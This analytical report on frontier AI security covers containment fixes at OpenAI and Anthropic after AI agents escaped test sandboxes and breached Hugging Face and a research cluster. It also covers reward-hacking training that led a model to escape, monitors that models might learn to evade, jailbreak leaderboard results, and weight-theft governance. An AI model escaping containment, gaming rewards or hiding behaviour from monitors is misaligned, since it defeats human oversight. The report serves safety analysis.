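Anthropic's experience suggests a further reason for the gap. In April it had begun a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But the effort missed tests, especially those run by outsiders. Security teams usually focus on protecting their most valuable assets, so a practice network of fictional companies, which holds nothing worth stealing, may get less protection even though the danger there comes from the model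 working in it.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious plans, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because the estimate is OpenAI's own and the company had improved the monitors with hindsight.

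### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed accounts of their repairs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Paused some training of models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold | Paused cyber tests, and riskier training for several weeks |
| Isolation | More barriers, so that one breach doesn't open the way to the internet | Stronger sandboxes for high-risk tests |
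| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitors for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools | A classifier that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access |
| Stopping | For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Training | Rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible | Repairs or removes tasks that reward cheating |

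The two companies agree that a test needs several barriers, monitoring while the model is working, and a person or system able to stop it. They also agree that impossible tasks are dangerous, because a model that can't succeed honestly may keep trying riskier methods. None of this was in the FMF's 2024 brief. It could reasonably be called the start of a common practice on containment, although the two companies arrived at it separately after similar accidents, and Meta's August statement promised only an investigation.

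Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how quickly to act. The recovered records of the Hugging Face attack show an average of about 150 actions an hour. At that pace, agents could take more than 70 further actions in half an hour. Anthropic's classifier acts before the model's command runs, but it also ends some harmless tests. OpenAI intends to move towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

If a model loses reward during training whenever a monitor flags it, it may learn to hide its behaviour instead of changing it. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training to avoid this, but it hasn't said how well the change works.

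#### Rules for outside testers

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape, under close human supervision, so that people can find weaknesses before the real test.
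- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed. They tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic says it also follows the rules internally. The rules could spread faster than a joint brief would, because testers work for several developers and may prefer one procedure for all of them. But Anthropic hasn't named the organisations that have committed or said who will inspect them.

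The rules don't specify what to do when a test needs the internet, as the UK institute's did. Anthropic plans to decide such cases with the tester, depending on whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes too far. A fully isolated test is safer but less realistic, so a developer might underestimate what the model would do for a real attacker. Safeguards also make testing safer, but a test with them in place doesn't measure the model's full ability. OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

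#### Training that rewards cheating

Training, rather than isolation, may explain why the models behaved as they did. OpenAI found that one of the main model's training runs had rewarded it for searching for hidden files and probing network settings. Anthropic tested a similar explanation by training a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

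The experiment is good evidence that such training can cause this behaviour, but not that it caused any particular incident. Anthropic calls such training one cause among several. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. Three of its models still broke into real systems, so better training can't replace containment.

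By November, OpenAI had included containment in its general account of how it manages risk. The outline of *Managing frontier AI risk* starts with sandboxes during research, then covers use inside the company and release to customers.

### The August letter

On 27 August, the day after its technical report, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, signed by more than 100 organisations. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Hugging Face, but not Meta or Irregular. They argue that current security practices won't be enough, that more defenders need AI models with hacking skills, and that the response has to be coordinated worldwide.

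The letter assigns tasks to four groups:

- **Organisations in general** should treat cyber defence as urgent, repair their most dangerous weaknesses and confirm that the repairs work. OpenAI also wants them to apply stronger standards to the systems they buy, build and deploy, give each user as little access as possible, and review code written by AI, according to SOCRadar, a security company.
- **Security and technology companies** should strengthen their existing tools with AI, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft ve Amazon gibi şirketler yapay zekaya yönelik ortak çağrı*.
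- **Governments** should coordinate defence, share intelligence, pay for the protection of essential services and help hospitals, water utilities and local authorities obtain defensive AI.
- **Frontier developers** should offer defenders access to models, money, training and practical help. They should also invest in continuous monitoring and improve their testing, according to Cumhuriyet and The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*.

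Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different* praises the letter for giving each group a detailed plan, which earlier appeals mostly lacked. But TechInformed points out that the letter is voluntary, sets no deadlines or sums of money, and doesn't say which signatories will provide the help. Some signatories linked the appeal to products they already sell.

A week later, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States and aiming for them to use it within six months. This promise is far more specific than the letter. It is also a discount on OpenAI's own service, so it probably costs the company less than a cash grant of that size and may bring in customers.

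The letter's emphasis is a little odd, given what had just happened. Most of it concerns attackers who will soon have powerful models, and only a small part asks developers to contain their own models. The broader warning is fair, since the agents at Hugging Face exploited weaknesses that a criminal could also have used. But repairing a hospital's software doesn't make an AI developer's tests safer, and the signatories could have set dates for the testing improvements within their control.

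### OpenAI's October blueprint

On 21 October OpenAI moved from asking for voluntary action to asking for legal requirements. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require frontier developers, inference providers (companies that host and run models), deployers and users to secure the systems they control. It cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry.

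Governments would also have a duty to encourage investment in security, help replace insecure old systems, give defenders advanced AI and strengthen public institutions. OpenAI separately supports independent assessments and government tests of models before release. It wants lawmakers to set agreed safeguards now and tighten them as they learn more, instead of waiting for a perfect law.

Making each party secure what it controls is a sensible way to divide the work, and it is close to the FMF's approach to agents. But the blueprint's opening summary gives no deadline for companies to comply, no investment amount and no minimum security level. OpenAI also left its proposals on slowing development for a later paper, which it promised "soon".

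Testing contractors are not one of the four groups either. A government could treat a company like Irregular as a user of the developer's model, which would require the company to secure its own test environments. Lawmakers would still need to decide whether the developer must check those environments before handing over a model with its safeguards removed.

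## What firms promise and what has been measured

Until lawmakers settle such duties, each frontier developer decides how well to guard its models and publishes part of that decision in its safety framework. Outsiders can compare these frameworks fairly easily, but they have a much harder time finding out what the companies do. The few public measurements mostly concern jailbreaks rather than theft.

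### Seven developers' commitments

The table below draws on the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July and on two OpenAI documents. The *Preparedness Framework*, now in its second version, contains OpenAI's own rules for severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. For the other five companies, the table relies on wording that METR quoted in December 2025, and some may have revised their policies since.

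| | Attacker named | Security level | What triggers it | Unreleased internal models | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Most attackers" | Its own ASL-3; RAND's SL4 only as a recommendation to the whole industry | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons for people with basic training | Partly, through regular risk reports | Yearly review of procedure; full review of risk reports only in some cases |
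| OpenAI | None in its main list of requirements | No RAND level; a programme aligned with the ISO 27001 standard | "High" capability in a tracked field, with more at "Critical" | Security controls apply during development | SOC 2 audits and other independent assessments |
| Google DeepMind | Implied by RAND's levels | SL2, SL3 or SL4 | SL2 for help with weapons, hacking or manipulation; SL3 for speeding up AI research; SL4 for automating it | Not stated | Not stated |
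| Meta | None | None | High or critical risk of a listed catastrophe | Implied, since only selected staff get access | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | No RAND level | High risk in a tracked capability | Not stated | Simulated attacks by third parties "where appropriate" |
| Amazon | None | None | A "critical capability threshold" | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | None | None; xAI says the protection is already in place | Not stated | Not stated |

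"Not stated" means the security passages METR quotes don't address the point. Another part of the policy may cover it, and all twelve policies METR studied include some plan for oversight.

Google DeepMind makes the most use of RAND's scale, which also makes its policy the easiest to criticise. Under the policy's recommendations, a model that gives real help with cyberattacks could be protected by SL2 defences, which RAND does not expect to stop a criminal syndicate. Google may well protect such a model better, but the policy doesn't commit it to.

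Microsoft's promise is close to RAND's definition of SL3, though Microsoft doesn't use that term. xAI goes a little further in one respect: it claims to stop any motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state, while Microsoft promises protection against "most" criminal groups. But METR quotes no list of measures behind xAI's claim, so readers have little to check it against.

Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its wording for the less dangerous "high" class has no such qualification. Meta could therefore keep its promise while leaving out an expensive security measure for the models whose theft would do the most harm.

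Amazon's policy does not specify which attackers it aims to stop or which security level it aims to reach, but it describes the company's existing defences in more detail than most. Amazon's data centres provide confidential computing, which RAND calls for only at SL4, and engineers need a hardware token to work with model data. RAND's scale rates a company by its weakest area, so these defences alone would not place Amazon at SL4, and the policy gives too little information to identify the weakest area.

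In Anthropic's 2025 policy, "most attackers" covered hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. It also covered state programmes, but only those that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard did not cover a foreign agency that picked out Anthropic and built an attack for it.

### Promises that changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends to all developers. The recommendations include security at roughly SL4 once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research.

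*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any protection it already had. Anthropic's reason for dropping the commitment is that one careful company can't make the industry safe. It argues that if it paused to build better defences while others carried on, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances.

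The current policy still requires a delay if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model able to automate AI research, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for its safety. Neither condition applies if Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case anyway, but a close race is probably the most likely situation, and it is the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

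Google DeepMind similarly recommends SL4 for a model that can automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it. Two leading developers therefore agree on the security level and when it is needed, but neither has promised to reach it alone, and no company will start if each waits for the others.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in which he speaks only for himself. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. People had got the impression that the company was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast". If he is right, the old promise was weaker than it looked, and Anthropic is now being more candid. But even a revisable promise has some force, because the company has to change it in public and explain why. Anthropic has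 now done that once, and the SL4 recommendation contains no similar promise that it would have to revise publicly.

In an earlier change that received less attention, Anthropic in May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. It had previously excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to lead to this, and that few employees could steal the weights.

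This is reasonable for the danger Anthropic had in mind, but less reasonable for a spy who would give the weights to a single government. RAND's SL3 includes defences against insiders, so ASL-3 is narrower in this respect, despite the matching number.

In October 2024 Anthropic also removed distillation from the attacks that its lower standard, ASL-2, was meant to resist. It reasoned that models at that level weren't dangerous enough for copying to matter. Sixteen months later it publicly accused other companies of distilling its models.

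#### Deadlines

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it treats as targets rather than firm commitments. It wants to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. On the same page, Anthropic says AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. The model for which the improvements matter most could therefore arrive months before they are complete, though Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then.

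The roadmap also shows how hard it is to keep a model on an isolated network, as the draft SL5 standard requires. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years, and moved the deadline for its first experiments from May to September. In October it reported a working prototype for testing how much isolation slows down research, but it had not built physical security to match. Few companies publish their delays, so a developer with no roadmap may be further behind without outsiders knowing.

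OpenAI had a different timing problem. In the second version of its framework, it said it expected to update the rules before any of its models reached the Critical level. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet specified what it would do at that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra.

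Eleven days later, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company had only expected to update the rules in time, so it broke no promise, but the most important rules were missing when it first needed them. Meanwhile, it worked on stronger monitoring and containment throughout training, as described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. This large, recurring overhead is better evidence of effort than a revised document would be.

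### Models that stay inside the company

Firms developed their frameworks to decide when a model is safe to release, but some of the riskiest models are never released to customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds. Researchers use "helpful-only" models, which have no trained refusals, to measure what a model can do. They train others to cheat or deceive so that they can study the behaviour. Developers also build models for their own AI research, and these may have access to the systems that train the next model.

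A helpful-only model would be useful to an intruder even if he couldn't copy it. With a researcher's login, he could get dangerous help just by asking, whereas with the public version he would need a jailbreak that also gets past the developer's filters.

A security rule tied to a capability threshold can miss such a model. The model may be easier to misuse than the released one but no more capable, so it crosses no new threshold. It may also be untested, because the company never planned to release it. The essay therefore recommends that developers keep an inventory of internal models, check each one automatically, and give the riskier ones a defence that could stop RAND's OC4 attackers.

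The inventory seems worth having, whatever it takes to compile. The OC4 defence is a much bigger demand, because no developer is known to have one and its restrictions would affect researchers every day. The author accepts that companies need to find out which restrictions their staff could tolerate.

OpenAI's rules cover internal models better than the essay suggests. The framework requires "appropriate security controls" while a High model is in development, whereas the essay says OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI's newer governance framework is narrower, covering internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around the people supervising it.

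Anthropic covers internal models in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. A report has to include an internal model if Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. Any model that does large-scale research entirely on its own meets this test automatically. The public learns from the reports that a dangerous internal model exists and what protects it, but the reporting requirement does not set a minimum level of protection.

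### Counting sections and scoring them

In the December 2025 edition of its policy comparison, METR found a section on securing model weights in 11 of 12 policies. Only the policy from Naver, a South Korean company, lacked one. METR was still displaying that edition in November 2026, so the count may not match the policies now in force.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
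| Measures against misuse after release | 12 |
| Weight security | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The count shows that developers agree weight security belongs in such a policy. It shows little about how strong the security is, because METR recorded only whether each policy included it. The 11 include Nvidia, whose policy has a sentence that limits access to essential staff and promises "rigorous security protocols", and Google DeepMind, whose policy sets a separate security level for each dangerous capability. Magic, a small developer, promises to follow RAND's recommendations if its models prove proficient in the dangerous areas it has listed.

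The same label can refer to very different levels of protection. At G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, "security level 2" is meant to make theft highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored attackers. RAND's SL2 is meant to defend against professionals with a budget of up to $10,000.

#### The SaferAI study

In the same month, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) published a more detailed comparison of the same 12 companies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

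Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8. The median was 18. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 39% |

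The 21 per cent score for risk treatment combines security against theft with safeguards against misuse and the evidence a company offers that its model is safe.

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy arrangements that other industries have used for decades. Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A risk executive and internal audit would both help a security chief who wants to delay a release, since each gives someone other than the head of product a reason to ask difficult questions.

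A low score does show that outsiders can't hold the company to much. The researchers found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important decisions, including whether to pause. Nobody can tell afterwards whether a company kept a promise worded that way. The researchers also found commitments that had weakened over time without clear justification.

The scores measure what companies publish, so a low score doesn't show that a company's defences are poor. A developer could guard its weights very well and still score close to zero because it had published only three vague sentences about them. A company could also score 54 per cent by copying the best clause from each rival, without putting any of them into practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that they judged whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. METR's method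 has the same weakness, though an empty commitment is less likely to satisfy Stelling and colleagues' 65 narrow questions than METR's nine broad ones.

The standard is also open to dispute. It comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study, and it requires a young industry to match the paperwork of much older ones. The researchers say low scores may be natural for that reason. This objection applies less to the comparison between companies, because all 12 faced the same questions. Anthropic's score is out of date, because the company rewrote its policy two months later.

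### What testers found

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested products instead of documents. Working for the research organisation FAR.AI, they tried to get four leading models to help in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area. The results are from the week of 13 July 2026.

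| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 designed with expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | None found |

The differences are very large, even though all these companies have safeguards against misuse in their policies. With expert guidance, more than three-quarters of the candidates worked on Grok and nearly half on Gemini. Most of the techniques were adapted from public ones, and Timm and colleagues say developers could block them with defences that competitors already use and have described openly. The gap probably doesn't exist because developers don't know how to close it, though cost or secrecy may explain some of it.

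Expert-guided testing produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse.

The zeros for Claude and GPT are encouraging but limited evidence of security. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. FAR.AI's collection of techniques allows more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 could work at that rate. The team also left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, and these methods are often more powerful. It describes its test as a minimum, so a model that passes may still be insecure.

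Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. In October it reported on an automated system that attacks its safeguards against biological weapons. The company compared the system with outside researchers who had competed for rewards, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the researchers had taken weeks or months. This is an improvement in testing, although only Anthropic has checked the result. But determined attackers with similar tools might find weaknesses that FAR.AI's simpler test missed.

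None of this measures protection against theft, but how easily a model can be jailbroken affects whether an attacker needs to steal it. RAND's weakest class of attacker, an amateur with up to $1,000, has no realistic chance of stealing xAI's weights but could afford to find about 17 universal jailbreaks for Grok at $58 each. A serious attacker would still prefer a stolen copy, but might not need one for a single request.

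FAR.AI tested no models from Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, so its leaderboard has no figures for three of the seven companies in the table of commitments.

### Whether leading developers have reached SL3

*Closing the AI Security Gap* supports its estimate of roughly SL3 only by defining the level. It gives no evidence about how any company meets that level, so the estimate needs checking against what the companies have published.

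Anthropic has published the most. In October 2024 it listed the controls it planned for ASL-3 and said many were already in place. The list included multi-person approval for access to model weights, temporary permissions, an insider-threat programme, decoy files that look like weights, simulated attacks by outside teams, and sweeps for listening devices. All resemble items on RAND's SL3 list. According to the essay, by February 2026 Anthropic was also using an SL4 measure that allows only approved software to run. It was also limiting outgoing data through the network, whereas SL4 requires the limits to be in hardware.

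Some evidence, including some in the same essay, counts against the claim. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview, and later that month the company accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code. The essay cites these lapses, together with the contractor breach in April, as signs of a low security baseline. That is hard to reconcile with SL3 across the board, though a company that is careless with its website may still protect its model weights strictly.

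In July, OpenAI's own agents took over one of its research clusters, which is also evidence against the assumption that its research systems were at SL3 that summer. But the agents were skilled and numerous, so the takeover doesn't prove that a criminal gang would have succeeded.

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that it meets SL3. Google DeepMind's policy recommends SL3 for certain models, and Microsoft says it requires something similar. xAI's statement comes closest to claiming to meet SL3, at least against outsiders. Anthropic says it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers", but that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness in future.

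SL3 is a reasonable guess for the best-guarded weights at the most careful companies, but it is a poor basis for planning. An official who assumed that every developer had reached SL3 would worry only about attacks by states, when some developers may still be vulnerable to criminals.

### Why no known theft is weak evidence

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review by an international group of experts, found that security varied between developers. It also found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This does not prove that the defences work, mainly because a theft could have gone undetected. The finding also depends partly on how "theft" is defined, since RAND had already counted at least one permanent leak of a leading model.

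Copying model weights leaves the originals in place. For a theft to become known, the developer has to notice the copying, connect it to the weights and tell somebody. Anthropic overlooked its own models' first break-ins for months, and RAND's interviewees said that most top-level state attacks never become public.

A lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence of good defences unless thefts usually become public. Suppose we think it equally likely that the industry's defences are good, with a 2 per cent chance of a theft each year, or bad, with a 30 per cent chance. If every theft became public, three years without a reported theft would raise our confidence in good defences from 50 to 73 per cent. If only one theft in five became public, the same three years would raise it to just 54 per cent. These figures are invented, but similar ones would lead to the same conclusion.

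Attackers may also have had easier options than stealing the weights. They could distil a model through ordinary accounts, jailbreak it, hire someone who knows how the company trained it, or download a free model that is nearly as good. Defences that nobody has tried to breach may still be weak. As the best closed models pull ahead in skills such as hacking, more attackers may decide that the weights are worth stealing, and past experience will be a poor guide to how the defences perform.

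The lack of known thefts is mild evidence that developers can resist the attackers SL3 is meant for, or that those attackers haven't tried very hard. A criminal gang that stole weights would have to demand a ransom or find a buyer, and either would probably attract attention. The lack of known thefts is almost no evidence about the attackers for whom RAND designed SL4 and SL5, because a state that wants to use a stolen model in secret has good reason to hide the theft.

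## Who checks compliance

A theft of model weights can stay secret for years, so somebody has to examine a developer's defences before they fail. The examiner could be the developer's own staff, an auditor it hires, an industry body or a government inspector. The choice matters because a developer that guards its weights badly suffers only part of the harm when someone steals them.

### Why a company may buy too little security

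Suppose a developer could spend $100 million a year to cut the yearly chance of losing its newest weights from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. A theft would cost the developer $500 million in lost business and cost everyone else $5 billion. On average, the spending would save the developer $40 million a year and the rest of the world $400 million. After paying for the security, society as a whole would be $340 million a year better off, but the developer would be $60 million a year worse off.

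In a RAND report, Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes that use penalties and rewards to make protection worth its cost to the companies that buy it. They found that a regime needs a body with authority, staff and money; clear requirements; a way to verify that companies meet them; and some means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less widely and left more gaps.

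This is evidence by analogy, since nobody has observed how much security the market would have produced in the same industries without the rules.

Developers sometimes spend more on security than their direct losses from a theft would predict. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January, partly to protect its weights better, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had caused the delay. Six weeks is a long time in this industry, so the company evidently cares about more than those losses. But Amodei doesn't think goodwill is enough. He argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

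### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues describe three regimes that would make companies meet common security standards, and a looser arrangement that would not.

| Option | Who runs it | What a failing company faces | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A new institute in the US Commerce Department, created by Congress | Rising penalties, then suspension of operations | High | High | High |
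| Authorisation for federal use | The agency that already approves cloud services for government | Loss of permission to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium with its own committees | Loss of its certificate, and publicity | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Companies and agencies together | Nothing | Low | Low | Low |

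The researchers rated the options by their own judgement, reasoning that only the government institute could make every high-risk developer take part, so only it could insist on defences against foreign states. The institute would inspect sites in person and test the companies' systems by attacking them itself. A federal buyer can refuse to do business with a careless developer, but a developer that sells little to the government can ignore it. An industry consortium has to keep its rules mild enough that companies will join.

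The developer in the example would adopt the measures if going without them cost it more than $60 million a year. If inspectors caught the omission half the time, the fine would have to exceed $120 million. A federal contract that brought in more than $60 million a year in profit would work equally well if the government would really cancel it over the omission.

Mitch and colleagues think strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter arrangements are suitable if the expected harm is less severe. So far the US government has chosen a fairly light arrangement.

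### The White House accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The press calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, analyses it under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes four commitments.

Each company promises "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave. The accord doesn't define "robust", and Cato asks which agency or document would. A control that looks robust on paper can still fail in use. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). An auditor who had read the shutdown procedure might well have approved it, because only a test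 would have exposed the fault.

The company also has to "empower" an internal team to make sure the controls are in place. This could mean that the team can delay a release, or only that it can write to someone who can. The difference matters because security chiefs usually need other executives' agreement to slow down research.

An external auditor then evaluates how well the company has done both of these things. The company chooses the auditor, who needs no government licence. Cato likes this flexibility. But the accord sets no common standard for auditors to apply, so a developer that planned for attacks by criminals and one that planned for attacks by foreign intelligence services could both get clean reports for carrying out their own plans.

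Finally, an independent committee of the board oversees the internal team and reviews the auditor's reports. American companies already have their accounts checked in much the same way, by an outside auditor who answers to a board committee. But financial auditors apply common rules and a public board inspects their firms, while the accord provides for neither common rules nor inspections of auditors.

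The accord sets no deadlines or penalties and names no auditors. It is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout, according to the newsletter AI Central. AI Central is probably too generous in claiming that every signatory already had all four layers. In December 2025 the SaferAI study gave seven of 12 companies zero for internal audit, though it scored only what they had published.

Cato describes the controls as tools for monitoring models, not for preventing their theft. Even an excellent audit under the accord could therefore leave the public knowing little about weight security. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed the accord, and it doesn't bind laboratories founded later. Cato suggests that courts might come to treat the four commitments as the industry's standard of care, but that would take years of lawsuits.

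The government does one check itself, a cybersecurity assessment. According to Semafor, it asks frontier developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release but doesn't plan to publish the details. The assessment looks at the damage a model could do if misused, so a developer could pass it and still store the weights carelessly.

### Whether the FTC could enforce a promise

Cato reports an argument that the accord has some force because it is public, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that breaks its word. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices and has often done so when companies exaggerated their security. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of overstating its encryption. Zoom settled and accepted an order to improve its security programme.

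To win such a case, the FTC has to show that a company made a claim that would mislead customers about something important to them. "Two people must approve every copy of the weights" is such a claim, and the FTC could prove it false with a single log file. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not robust, or that it broke a promise about what it "should" do.

The penalty may also be small. The FTC usually obtains an order for a first deception, and fines follow only if the company violates it. This does little to change the $60 million sum, although an order requiring years of outside assessments would cost the company something. Companies would also learn to promise less, because a developer that publishes exact controls gives the FTC more claims to check than one that publishes three vague sentences.

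Cato worries that the accord gives the government too much discretion, because it doesn't specify what the government may do to a company that falls short or whether a positive audit protects the company. An administration could go easy on a friendly developer and impose export controls on another. This is a serious objection even for people who want strict enforcement, since companies comply more readily with rules they can predict.

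The FTC can investigate AI developers without the accord. On 30 September it disclosed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for weeks. According to AI Central, the investigation concerns how the companies disclosed and contained the year's incidents with agents.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

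Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is best treated as a plan, since OpenAI's statement describes work in progress and none of the three is known to have announced a launch by early December.

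The companies had first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

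The authority would reportedly have four jobs:

- support tests of models by third parties before release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The accord lacks a recognised qualification for auditors and an agreed list of what "robust" means. With both, auditors could produce reports that outsiders can compare.

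The working group hadn't decided whether the planned standards authority should test models itself or leave this to the Commerce Department's centre, CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources. The authority would decide which models count as frontier models, but the group hadn't settled who could join. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first evaluations. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

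According to 李's summary, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by setting up a new organisation. The three companies already belong to the forum, which has published security advice since 2024 but has not inspected anyone. A second body would be worth having if it carried out inspections.

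### How far the FINRA comparison goes

FINRA is a private organisation, funded by brokers, that writes and enforces many of the rules they follow. The companies' plan is similar in these respects. But FINRA gets most of its power from federal law and from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator that oversees it.

A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, and it loses most of its business if FINRA expels it. An AI developer expelled from the new authority could keep selling its models unless customers or governments had begun to require membership.

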